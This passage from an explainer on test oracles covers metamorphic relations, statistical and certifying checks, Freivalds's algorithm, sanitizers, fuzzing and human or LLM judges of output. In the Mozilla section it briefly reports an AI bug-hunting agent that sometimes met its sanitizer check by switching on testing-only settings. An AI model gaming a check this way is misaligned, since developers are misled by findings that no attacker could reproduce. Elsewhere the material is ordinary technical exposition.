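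More guidance helps. A method that combined detailed instructions, self-checking and expert feedback found all 44 relations that experts had identified for a program used in designing thermal safety systems, plus 24 more. But Zheng and colleagues warn that the bottleneck may shift from finding relations to checking whether they are valid.

Relations for language are especially easy to get wrong. Suppose a program classifies film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" shouldn't change the result. But if the program gives a score from one to five stars, the change may well deserve an extra star, and a tester who requires equal scores will raise a false alarm. If the tester allows a difference of up to three stars, the relation will miss most faults.

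Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MR-Coupler*, make the task easier by looking for pairs of related functions in a program's code. If one function encrypts a text and another decrypts it, encrypting and then decrypting should return the original text:

$$\mathrm{decrypt}(\mathrm{encrypt}(x)) = x$$

In one example, an encryption function ignored the user's key and used a default one. Its output looked like any other encrypted text, so a tester could not have noticed the fault by reading it. Decrypting with the user's key revealed the problem. If the decryption function had made the same mistake, it would have recovered the original text and the test would have passed.

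MR-Coupler gives each pair to a language model, which writes a test. It then runs the test with additional inputs on the program and on copies with seeded faults. A valid relation should hold at least as often for the original as for the faulty copies, so the tool discards a test that passes less often on the original. This makes sense if the original is mostly correct, but the tool could discard a valid test if a seeded fault cancels out a real one.

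Xu and colleagues compared their tool with other methods on 100 human-written tests and 50 real bugs. The tool produced valid tests for over 90% of its tasks and raised 36.56% fewer false alarms than the other methods. Its tests revealed 22 of the 50 bugs. Language models can thus supply many valid relations, but those relations may still miss important faults.

### Programs with random output

A program that uses random numbers can violate a relation without being faulty. For example, in a simulation that estimates how long customers wait in a queue, doubling both the time between arrivals and the time to serve each customer should double the average wait. But two runs rarely give exactly the same average even with identical settings, so an exact comparison would almost always fail.

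Guderlei and Mayer proposed checking such relations with statistical tests, as Barr and colleagues recount. The tester runs the simulation $n$ times with the original settings and $n$ times with the doubled ones. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the average waits over the two sets of runs, and let $s_x$ and $s_y$ be their standard deviations. The tester then calculates

$$z = \frac{\bar{y} - 2\bar{x}}{\sqrt{(s_y^2 + 4s_x^2)/n}}$$

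If the relation holds, $z$ will be more than 2.58 from zero only about 1% of the time. Suppose the average wait rises from 5 minutes to 10.3, with standard deviations of 2 and 4. With 400 runs of each kind, $z$ is about 1.1, so the extra 0.3 minutes could easily be chance. With 10,000 runs of each kind, the same averages give a $z$ of 5.3, and the tester should look for a fault. A test may therefore pass only because it had too few runs to detect the difference.

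A statistical check of this kind is no longer complete, because it sometimes rejects a correct program. At the 1% significance level, a tester who checks 1,000 relations should expect about ten false alarms even if the program has no faults. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but detecting the same fault then takes more runs.

For a simulation, the tester can often avoid the problem by using the same sequence of random numbers in both runs. This doesn't always work for language models, whose outputs can vary between runs even with settings that should remove the randomness. Zheng and colleagues found that studies of language models often ran each test only once or a few times, which may not be enough to distinguish a fault from ordinary variation. AgentAssay, a recent tool for testing AI agents, has an "inconclusive" verdict in addition to pass and fail.

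## When is an answer easier to check than to compute?

A partial oracle can reject wrong answers but can't confirm that an answer is right. For some programs a tester can do both, even if they could never have worked out the answer themselves. Factoring is the standard example. Finding two whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but once a program returns 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them. If the product is 8,051 and neither number is 1, the answer is correct. This check is therefore a sound and complete oracle for the program.

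Factoring a large number takes far more work than checking the factors. In September 2026 an engineer at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, a result that can be checked with a single multiplication. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), the engineer used no new algorithm, and Claude's part was to coordinate the computing.

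RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only while factoring stays hard, and nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had found a much faster way to factor. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, reported that the result was theoretical and did not threaten today's encryption. A faster factoring method would weaken RSA, but testers could still check its answers by multiplying the factors.

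### Answers that are nearly right

A tester can check the solution of an equation by substituting it back in. But computers round numbers, so the two sides rarely match exactly. Suppose a program solves $3.9x = 1$ and returns $x = 0.256$. Substituting gives $3.9 \times 0.256 = 0.9984$, and the tester has to decide whether that is close enough to 1.

Weyuker recommended a method from numerical analysis: find a nearby equation that the answer solves exactly, then check whether it is close enough to the original. If a program gives 0.256 as the solution of $3.9x = 1$, its answer is the exact solution of $3.90625x = 1$. Numerical analysts call the change in the problem, here 0.00625, the backward error. If 3.9 came from an instrument that reads to one decimal place, the true value could be anything from 3.85 to 3.95. That range includes 3.90625, so the answer is as good as the data allow. If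 3.9 is exact, the tester needs another reason to accept the change.

A small backward error doesn't guarantee that the answer is close to the true one. The equations

$$x + y = 2, \qquad x + 1.0001y = 2.0001$$

have the solution $x = 1$, $y = 1$. A program that returns $x = 2$, $y = 0$ has solved a system that differs only in having 2 instead of 2.0001 on the right, yet both of its numbers are wrong by 1. If the data are accurate to only three decimal places, nobody can tell which solution is better. If they are exact, the program is wrong.

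Sometimes the tester can also limit the error in the answer itself. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, give the example of a program that returns 1.58 as the square root of 2.5. For any estimate $x_0$ of $\sqrt{a}$,

$$|\sqrt{a} - x_0| = \frac{|a - x_0^2|}{\sqrt{a} + x_0}$$

The tester doesn't know $\sqrt{2.5}$, but it is certainly more than 1. The error is therefore less than $0.0036 / 2.58$, or about 0.0014.

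### Checking a product with random numbers

Schools used to teach a quick check for multiplication called casting out nines, which the medieval mathematician al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra. The student adds up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit is left. For 83 × 97, this gives 2 and 7. Their product is 14, which reduces to 5. The digits of the correct answer, 8,051, also reduce to 5, so it passes. But the wrong answer 8,015 passes too, because swapping two digits doesn't change their sum.

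The method works because reducing a number in this way gives its remainder after division by 9 (with 9 in place of 0). It misses an error whenever the wrong answer differs from the right one by a multiple of 9, as 8,015 does. Dividing by 7 instead would expose this error, since 83 × 97 leaves a remainder of 1 and 8,015 leaves none. Every divisor misses some errors, but the difference between a wrong answer and the right one has only a limited number of prime divisors. McConnell and colleagues prove that a prime chosen at random from a large enough range will expose a wrong product with high probability.

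In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds used a similar idea to check the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Lecture notes for the University of Washington's *CSE525* call it one of the first published uses of randomness in algorithms. Suppose a program multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices, $A$ and $B$, and returns $C$. To check that $C = AB$:

1. Draw a vector $r$ of $n$ random numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
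2. Calculate $Br$, then multiply the result by $A$ to get $A(Br)$.
3. Calculate $Cr$.
4. Reject $C$ if the two results differ.

For example, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. There are four possible vectors, and two of them expose the error:

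| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | rejected |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | rejected |

A wrong product of any size passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has at least one entry $d_{ij}$ that isn't zero. The check passes only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero, including

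$$(Dr)_i = d_{ij} r_j + \sum_{k \neq j} d_{ik} r_k$$

If we draw $r_j$ last, the sum on the right is already fixed, and the two possible values of $r_j$ give totals that differ by $d_{ij}$. At most one of these totals can be zero, so the check rejects $C$ at least half the time.

Each round uses a fresh random vector, so a wrong product passes $k$ rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$. For twenty rounds this bound is 1 in 1,048,576. A correct product always passes if the arithmetic is exact. With rounded numbers, the tester has to allow a small difference, which brings back the problem of choosing a tolerance.

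A version published by NIST draws the entries of $r$ from a normal distribution instead. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product then passes with probability zero, because $r$ would have to fall exactly in a lower-dimensional set, like a line in a plane. Its developers intended it for very large matrices and computers prone to soft errors, which are temporary hardware faults.

### How much cheaper is the check?

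Multiplying two matrices by the textbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications, which is a trillion for $n = 10{,}000$. One round of Freivalds's check takes at most $3n^2$, or 300 million. Twenty rounds take at most 0.6% as many multiplications as the textbook method. The check must calculate $A(Br)$ rather than $(AB)r$ to be faster, because calculating $(AB)r$ would require multiplying the matrices.

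In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster way to multiply matrices, which takes about $n^{2.81}$ operations, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected it to reach 2, which would have made multiplying almost as fast as checking. In October 2026 OpenAI published an upper bound of 9/4, which *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains for other researchers. In November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, and formalised the result in Lean. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument.

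The proof rules out any exponent below 9/4, so for large enough $n$, Freivalds's check will always take fewer steps than any method that multiplies matrices by ordinary arithmetic. The guaranteed advantage grows slowly, though, as $n^{9/4}/n^2 = n^{1/4}$, which is 10 for $n = 10{,}000$ and 100 for $n = 100$ million. Maier points out that the theorem concerns growth rates and won't change practical computing. For matrices of the sizes people normally use, the saving over the textbook method is a better guide to the check's advantage.

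### Programs that check their own work

Freivalds's check never runs the program a second time. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of checkers that may do so. Suppose a program is meant to calculate a function $f$, and a tester wants to check its answer for one input $x$. A checker in their sense can run the program on other inputs and must meet two conditions:

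- If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
- If the program's answer for $x$ is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability.

The checker may reject a correct answer for $x$, but only if the program is wrong on some other input.

One of their checkers is for programs that decide whether two networks are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the program answers that networks $G$ and $H$ are not isomorphic. The checker picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program on the shuffled network and $G$, without revealing which network it picked. If $G$ and $H$ are not isomorphic, a correct program answers yes whenever the checker picked $G$ and no whenever it picked $H$. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled network looks the same in both cases, so the program has at best an even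 chance of giving the expected answer in each round, and about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in all of twenty rounds.

If the program reports that the networks are isomorphic, the checker runs it on further inputs to match up their points one by one, then checks the completed matching directly.

Like metamorphic testing, this method runs the program on related inputs and compares the answers. A checker comes with a proof that wrong answers rarely pass, whereas a metamorphic relation may miss the same fault on every input. A grant summary on Grantome contrasts checkers, whose guarantee covers only the input checked, with formal verification, which establishes before a program runs that it is correct on all inputs.

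### Certificates

Checking becomes easier if the program returns some evidence along with its answer. McConnell and colleagues call a program's method a certifying algorithm if it returns an answer $y$ and a certificate $w$, which lets a simpler program confirm that $y$ is correct for the input $x$. Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn express the requirement as

$$\forall x, y, w: \; \varphi(x) \wedge W(x, y, w) \Rightarrow \psi(x, y)$$

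Here $\varphi(x)$ means that the input is valid, $W(x,y,w)$ that the certificate meets the checker's conditions, and $\psi(x,y)$ that the answer is correct.

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. In mathematical terms, each guest is a point, each quarrel is a line between two points, and the problem is whether the points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. An ordinary program returns only yes or no. A certifying program that answers yes also returns a seating plan, and the checker goes through the list of quarrels to confirm that the two guests in each one sit at different tables.

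If the answer is no, the certificate is a cycle with an odd number of quarrels. Say Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann. If Ann sits at the first table, Ben must sit at the second and Cara at the first, but then Cara is with Ann. The same thing happens in any odd cycle, because the people along it have to alternate between the two tables.

A small change to the usual method produces both certificates:

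1. Seat one guest at the first table.
2. Seat everyone who has quarrelled with that guest at the other table. Do the same for each newly seated guest, and record whose quarrel decided each seat. If some guests have no link to those already seated, start again with one of them.
3. If no two guests at the same table have quarrelled, return the plan.
4. Otherwise, take two such guests and follow the records back until their trails meet. The two trails and the quarrel between the guests form an odd cycle.

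The cycle must be odd because the two guests are at the same table, so their trails are either both even or both odd in length. The sum of those lengths is even, and the last quarrel adds one.

The host only needs to understand why this particular odd cycle rules out a seating plan, not the harder proof that every impossible guest list contains one. McConnell and colleagues consider an easily understood certificate as important as a simple checker. A complete record of the program's calculation would not qualify as a certificate, because a user would have to prove the program correct before knowing that the record proved anything.

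Sometimes the ordinary output is already enough. In the road network from Chen and colleagues' work on metamorphic testing, the faulty program returned 11 km as the distance from A to B, although a direct road was only 5 km long. Suppose the program instead returns $D(v)$, the distance from A to every point $v$. If all roads have a positive length, these distances are correct if and only if

- $D(A) = 0$
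- for every road from $u$ to $v$, $D(v)$ is at most $D(u)$ plus the length of the road
- every point $v$ other than A has a road from some $u$ for which the two are equal.

The second condition rules out distances that are too long, and the third rules out ones that are too short. The faulty result fails the second condition because 11 is more than 0 + 5.

### The bug that led to certificates in LEDA

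LEDA is a library of programs for networks and geometry. In 1991 its developers added a test of whether a network can be drawn without lines crossing. They based it on an algorithm that was known to be correct, and tried it on a small number of networks. Two years later, a researcher sent two of the developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a network that the program had reported as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. They took some days to find the bug.

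Mehlhorn and Näher decided that a program should justify its answers in a way the user can easily check. For a yes, the new version lists the lines around each point in anticlockwise order. The checker uses these lists to count the regions of the drawing, and confirms that a connected network satisfies

$$\text{points} + \text{regions} = \text{lines} + 2$$

When the answer is no, the program identifies one of two patterns that can't be drawn without lines crossing. One has five points, all joined to each other. The other has two groups of three points, with every point joined to all three in the other group. Either pattern may have extra points along its lines.

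The program has about 900 lines of code, and its two checkers have 130. Another LEDA program, which pairs up as many points of a network as possible, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. The original drawing test took time proportional to the size of the network, but the first version that produced certificates took time proportional to the square of the size. Mehlhorn and Näher later found a certifying method as fast as the original test.

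With certificates, testers can use any input, including inputs whose answers nobody knows. A system can also keep checking answers after its release. If the checker rejects an answer, the answer may still be right, because the fault may have affected only the certificate.

### Certifying that there is no answer

McConnell and colleagues mention that version 4.2 of Mathematica, a widely used mathematics program, returned 2 when asked for the smallest $x$ that satisfies both $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. Substituting 2 into the first equation exposes the mistake. But if the program had correctly reported that there was no solution, substitution could not have confirmed it, because there would have been no value to substitute.

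If a system of linear equations has no solution, multiplying the equations by suitable numbers and adding them can always cancel the unknowns and leave a contradiction. For example, subtracting $x = 1$ from $x = 2$ gives $0 = 1$. In matrix notation, a certificate that $Ax = b$ has no solution is a vector $c$ for which $c^T A = 0$ but $c^T b \neq 0$. The standard method for solving linear equations can produce this vector with little extra work.

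Other problems are less symmetrical. Suppose a program looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. If it finds some, the values are a short certificate. If there are none, it can return a resolution proof, a chain of simple deductions that ends in a contradiction. Each step is easy to check, but the number of steps may grow exponentially with the length of the formula. (Many such programs write these deductions to a proof log for a separate proof checker.)

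McConnell and his co-authors disagreed with several colleagues who suggested that certificates should have to be short, because that would exclude many useful cases. One such case is a shortest round trip through 85,900 cities. Adding up the trip's length is easy, but certifying it means showing that no other trip is shorter. Researchers did this by dividing the possible trips into groups and calculating a minimum length for each group.

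Some problems may still have no known suitable certificate. McConnell and colleagues didn't know of one for a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. In 2010 they also had no fast certifying test for whether a network stays connected when it loses any two points, but other researchers later found one.

In theory, a program can always certify its answer by returning its own code, a proof that the code is correct and a record of the run. This is little help in practice, because people mostly use certificates when they don't have such a proof.

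### Faults in the checker and the specification

A faulty checker can accept a wrong answer, which is why McConnell and colleagues want checkers to be as simple as possible. They criticise Blum and Kannan's theory for allowing complicated checkers while assuming they are correct. A short checker is also easier to prove correct, and programmers can write it in a slower language that suits such proofs. Noschinski and colleagues distinguish the mathematical statement about certificates from the checker program, which works on data in a computer's memory. A checker based on a correct theorem could still misread how the program stores a network.

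The checker also needs the original input. If a sorting program overwrites its input with zeros and returns a list of zeros, a checker that compares the output with the altered input will not detect the error. The checker can keep its own copy of the input, but comparing the elements of two lists efficiently usually means sorting them, which is the job of the program under test. One solution is to let the program move elements only by calling a trusted routine that swaps two of them. The output then contains the same elements as the input, so the checker only has to confirm their order.

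Even a perfect checker can accept a wrong answer if it relies on a false assumption about the input. To show that a number is missing from a sorted list, a search program can return two neighbouring elements, one smaller than the number and one larger. Suppose the program searches for 6 in the unsorted list 4, 10, 6, 15, 18, 25, 40. It reports that 6 is missing and returns 4 and 10 as its certificate. The checker accepts this, although 6 is the third element. The checker could first confirm that the list is sorted, but reading the whole list would take much longer than the search.

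A specification can also describe the wrong problem. If the host forgets to list a quarrel, the checker may accept a seating plan that puts two enemies side by side.

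## What do crashes and other obvious failures reveal?

A tester can recognise some failures without knowing what the program is for. For example, someone who has never heard of leap years can tell that isLeapYear has a fault if it crashes on 1900.

The earliest research on such implicit oracles, according to Barr and colleagues, dealt with programs that do several things at once and can deadlock, meaning that each part waits for another and none can continue. Testers now look for many other signals:

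| Signal | What happens | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | the program stops abnormally | the operating system |
| Hang | the program doesn't finish | a time limit |
| Invalid memory access | the program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved | AddressSanitizer |
| Memory leak | the program keeps memory it can no longer use | AddressSanitizer |
| Uninitialised memory | the program uses a value it never set | MemorySanitizer |
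| Data race | two parts of the program use the same memory without coordination, and at least one changes it | ThreadSanitizer |
| Undefined arithmetic | for example, the program divides by zero | UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer |

The last five signals are often invisible in an ordinary run. Sanitizers expose them by adding checks to the program during compilation.

### How a sanitizer exposes a silent error

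The programming language C doesn't check whether a program stays within the memory it has reserved. Suppose a programmer stores the lengths of the twelve months in an array:

```c
int days[12] = {31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31};

int days_in_month(int m) {
    return days[m];
}
```

C numbers the array's 12 elements from 0 to 11, but the programmer uses 1 for January and 12 for December. For December, the function reads the memory just after the array and typically returns whatever number is there. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could expose a server's private keys, also let a program read past the end of reserved memory.

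AddressSanitizer leaves forbidden strips of memory between arrays and checks each read and write before it happens. The read for December lands in one of these strips, so the program stops and prints a report. An index of 5,000 might skip the strip and land in another array, where AddressSanitizer would allow it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can catch such an index too, because it compares the index with the array's declared size. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (Ni and Li, 2025) includes an example with a one-element array that produces the message "index 1 out of bounds for type 'int [1]'".

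The same mistake makes the function wrong for every month from January to November except July, which is as long as August. For example, it returns 28 for January and 31 for February. These reads stay inside the array, so no sanitizer reports them. If the programmer responds to the December report by adding a thirteenth element, 31, the sanitizer will stop reporting an error, but the function will still return the wrong answer for ten months.

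### Fuzzing

With an implicit oracle, testing extra inputs takes the tester little work because the verdict is automatic. The oracle also applies to every input, as Barr and colleagues point out, whereas a specification often covers only some. For example, a tester knows that a text editor shouldn't crash when given 100,000 random characters, even without deciding what it should do with them.

Fuzzing runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes and other obvious failures. Miller, Fredriksen and So got the idea when one of them was working from home over a telephone line on a rainy night. The rain added stray characters to the commands, and these crashed several standard programs. The three researchers then wrote a program called fuzz to produce random characters, and gave its output to 88 programs that came with Unix. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX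 Utilities* (1989) reports that between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung, depending on the version of Unix. The researchers recorded every other run as a success, but noted that this didn't mean the output was correct.

Most fuzzers now use the program's behaviour to choose new inputs. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), describe the procedure:

1. Pick an input from a collection and change it slightly.
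2. Run the program on the changed input.
3. If the run crashes, exceeds the time limit or triggers a sanitizer, report the input.
4. Otherwise, if the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection.

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. As of September 2025 it covered 1,311 projects, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026). Google reports on its *OSS-Fuzz* page that by May 2025 the service had helped people find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs.

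Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 bug reports from OSS-Fuzz. About 52% concerned failures such as timeouts, memory leaks and running out of memory, which mainly make a program unavailable. Another 14% involved reads that could expose confidential data, and 2% involved writes outside reserved memory, which can let an attacker take control. A further 23% indicated logic errors, such as an integer overflow or a failed assertion.

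### Checking bug reports from AI systems

Language models can find faults by reading code, but they also report faults that don't exist. In October 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports under the programme because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers.

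Such reports are much easier to check if the model has to supply an input that triggers a sanitizer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a model reads a program's code, runs the program to check for suspected faults, and submits a report with steps to reproduce them. The system uses AddressSanitizer to confirm memory errors. The researchers also sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to Firefox's developers, and all of them turned out to be real.

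Mozilla, which develops Firefox, then built a similar system of its own. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 security bugs that the newer model had found. One involved a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit field, much as ten teams overflowed the counter in the baseball program. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years. An implicit oracle, like a pseudo-oracle, can detect failures only on inputs that are tested.

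In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla's Brian Grinstead described the check for memory errors: "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't". If the AI agent doesn't, the system tells it to keep working until it does. That instruction may lead the agent to trigger the sanitizer in a way that no attacker could. Mozilla saw fewer than 15 false alarms, most of them because the agent had changed a precondition, such as by turning on a testing-only setting.

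Testers also can't tell from crashes alone how many faults there are. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares a fuzzer, Fuzzilli, with an AI system, BigSleep, on the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Both send their findings to the same service, which sorts crashes and files bug reports. Between April and September 2026, Fuzzilli produced 178 reports labelled as vulnerabilities and BigSleep produced 95. But the service compares crashes by which functions were running at the time, so it sometimes mistakes two crashes with the same cause for separate bugs. After Groß excluded duplicates, intended behaviour and reports that led to no fix, Fuzzilli had 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep had 45.

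Only about 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. Groß thinks this figure is probably too low, and separate experiments suggested an overlap of about 60%. Either way, each system found faults that the other missed, even though both relied on crashes to detect them.

### When a crash is not a fault

An implicit oracle that rejects every run producing a signal will sometimes reject correct behaviour. Barr and colleagues note that crashing may be acceptable or even desirable, as in a system designed to find crashes. A program may also stop on purpose to avoid continuing with damaged data. Mozilla gives its lowest security rating to what it calls a safe crash.

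Time and memory limits are especially hard to set. A program that needs two minutes for a large file may be working correctly, but a fuzzer with a one-minute limit will report a hang. *OSS-Fuzz* (2017), Google's progress report on its fuzzing service, states that developers had fixed about 75% of the more than 300 timeouts and out-of-memory failures reported to them. Not every project regarded these as bugs, but fixing them let the fuzzers reach more of the code.

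Some failures don't recur when a tester repeats the run. Ding and Le Goues classified 13% of their bug reports as flaky for this reason, including 30% of the timeouts. Developers had left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. The researchers suspect that some weren't faults in the software, since a program can time out because a resource it needs is temporarily unavailable. But a data race can also cause a failure in one run and not in the next, so a tester can't dismiss a failure just because it doesn't recur. Shirai and colleagues found that reproducibility differed widely between programming languages, with about 98.8% of reported bugs reproducible in the median Rust project and about 50% in the median Go project.

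Sanitizers can raise false alarms too. Some can report unsigned integer overflow in C, for example, even though the language defines the result and programmers deliberately use it when calculating checksums.

### What crashes miss

Missed faults are a bigger problem, because a program can return a wrong answer without any signal. Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect check when a model looks for logic bugs, where the code does something its designers didn't intend. If a login page accepts a wrong password, the program may still run normally.

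Programs that run JavaScript have a similar problem. They translate code while it runs and rearrange it for speed. *Jit Picking Differential Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines* (2022) explains that mistakes in this process often produce only slightly wrong results, which sanitizers don't detect.

Compiler studies give some idea of how many faults a crash detector would miss. Csmith, Orion and LegoFuzz, the tool that Ni and Li built, can all expose wrong translations as well as crashes. Here is how many of the bugs each tool found were silent:

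| Tool | Bugs counted | Wrong translations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith (only bugs that appeared with optimisation off) | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| Orion | 147 | 95 | 65% |
| LegoFuzz | 66 | 30 | 45% |

A tester who watched the compiler only for crashes and hangs would have missed roughly half of these bugs or more, though a few of those might still have been found if the wrongly translated program itself crashed. These shares can't be used to estimate the proportion of silent faults among all compiler bugs, because they depend on the tool and because earlier testers had probably removed more of the crashes, which are easier to notice.

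LegoFuzz shows how much work it takes to find silent faults. A language model first rewrites functions from real projects, and sanitizers help identify inputs on which each function has a defined result. LegoFuzz then combines the functions into programs of up to tens of thousands of lines, each of which prints a checksum, as Csmith's programs do. The sanitizers help ensure that these programs are valid, but they don't check the compiler itself.

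Two earlier tools that used language models, Fuzz4All and WhiteFox, found no wrong translations in C compilers. Ni and Li attribute this to short or invalid test programs. Only about 37% of the C programs that Fuzz4All generated for GCC were valid. Invalid programs can still reveal crashes, because a compiler shouldn't crash on any input, but they have no correct translation, so they can't reveal a wrong one.

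Programmers can help a fuzzer detect more faults by adding assertions, because the fuzzer treats a failed assertion like any other crash. How much this helps depends on the assertion. In the calendar program with the thirteenth element, an assertion that February has fewer than 30 days would fail, because the function returns 31. An assertion that the twelve months add up to 365 days would pass, because the extra 31 at the end replaces January's missing 31.

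## Can people or language models judge the output instead?

When a tester has no second program, useful relation or certificate, and the program doesn't crash, a person has to judge whether the output is right. Researchers call this person a human oracle. Barr and colleagues divide the human oracle's work into writing checks and judging test results. Much of the research aims to reduce this work by giving people fewer tests or easier ones.

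### Fewer and clearer tests

A tool can discard tests that run only code already covered by other tests. If it cuts 100,000 tests to 500, a person can judge them in a little over eight hours, at a minute each. But the discarded tests may include the ones that reveal a fault. Suppose isLeapYear has a single faulty line, which checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. Every test runs that line, so the tool might keep 2024 and discard 1900, which the function wrongly reports as a leap year.

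Tools can also shorten each test. Randomly generated tests often contain long series of calls, many of which aren't needed for the test's purpose. Removing those calls leaves less for a person to read.

Another way to save time is to make the inputs easier to understand. Random generators produce strings of meaningless characters, and a person has to work out what the program should do with each one. Barr and colleagues describe work by Afshan and colleagues, who used a statistical model of language to generate more readable text. People then judged the outputs faster and more accurately. Other tools take realistic text from web pages. However, programmers have usually thought about realistic inputs, so strange ones may be better at exposing some kinds of fault.

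Testers can also pay large numbers of people online to judge outputs. Pastore and colleagues showed that this can work, but the workers needed a clear task description and enough documentation to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Someone therefore still has to write down what the program should do.

### How Daikon proposes invariants

A person can save more work by approving a general rule once and letting a computer apply it to every later run. Daikon, the tool that proposes invariants from a program's behaviour, supplies such rules. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, explain how it works:

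1. Run the program and record the values of its variables whenever it enters or leaves a procedure.
2. Test 75 kinds of condition on those variables, such as "x is not zero", "x is at most y" or "this list is sorted".
3. Discard every condition that a recorded value violates.
4. Discard conditions that could easily have held by chance, and those that follow from other conditions.
5. Report the rest as likely invariants.

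To see why step 4 matters, suppose a variable can take ten equally likely values, including 0. If Daikon records it only twice, the chance that neither value is 0 is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the absence of 0 is no reason to think it impossible. If Daikon records 50 values, the chance that none is 0 falls to $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. The user decides how small this probability must be before Daikon reports the condition.

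One of Ernst and colleagues' examples is a stack that keeps its items in a fixed-size array. A variable holds the position of the top item, or −1 if the stack is empty. Daikon correctly reported that this variable always lies between −1 and the last position in the array. It also reported that no item on the stack is ever null, Java's value for a missing object. But the stack does accept null, and the tests had never put one on it. The chance filter can't remove this false invariant, because running more tests of the same kind only makes it look more certain.

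Ernst and colleagues consider such a report valuable because it shows the programmer what the tests left out. But if the invariant were used as an oracle, it would raise a false alarm whenever someone legitimately put null on the stack.

### Can people recognise the wrong invariants?

In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues gave 30 students at two South Korean universities a printout of a Java class, which implemented a stack, a matrix or a polynomial function, with between 84 and 127 of Daikon's invariants. The students marked each invariant as correct or incorrect. To find out which invariants were really incorrect, the researchers tried to violate each one with 100,000 random tests and a second test generator that ran for 24 hours. They then examined by hand the invariants that no test had violated.

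The students accepted many of the incorrect invariants. There were six groups, one for each class at each university, and the average share of incorrect invariants that a group misclassified ranged from 26% to 59%, with a mean of 45% across the groups. The groups also misclassified between 9% and 32% of the correct invariants. Accepting an incorrect invariant leads to false alarms, and rejecting a correct one loses a check that might have found a fault.

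The students had only 24 to 42 seconds per invariant, which may explain some of their errors. But their task was easier than a real tester's in one way, because they only had to judge whether each invariant matched the code, not whether the code did what its programmer intended.

An earlier study of 33 people had suggested that removing incorrect invariants was usually easy, but those participants had a tool that tried to prove the invariants. Staats and colleagues' students had no such tool. Neither the complexity of the code nor the students' grades or experience explained how well they did. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (2019) also reports that classifying invariants from real programs is complicated, because people often have to read the surrounding code. The study used two annotators and left out any invariant they could not agree on.

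### Reviewing assertions from a language model

Language models can write assertions from a program's documentation, but somebody still has to check them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers judge such assertions. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject at least one correct output.

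The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from random guessing. They spent around 100 seconds on each judgement, so a time limit like the students' doesn't seem to explain the result. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

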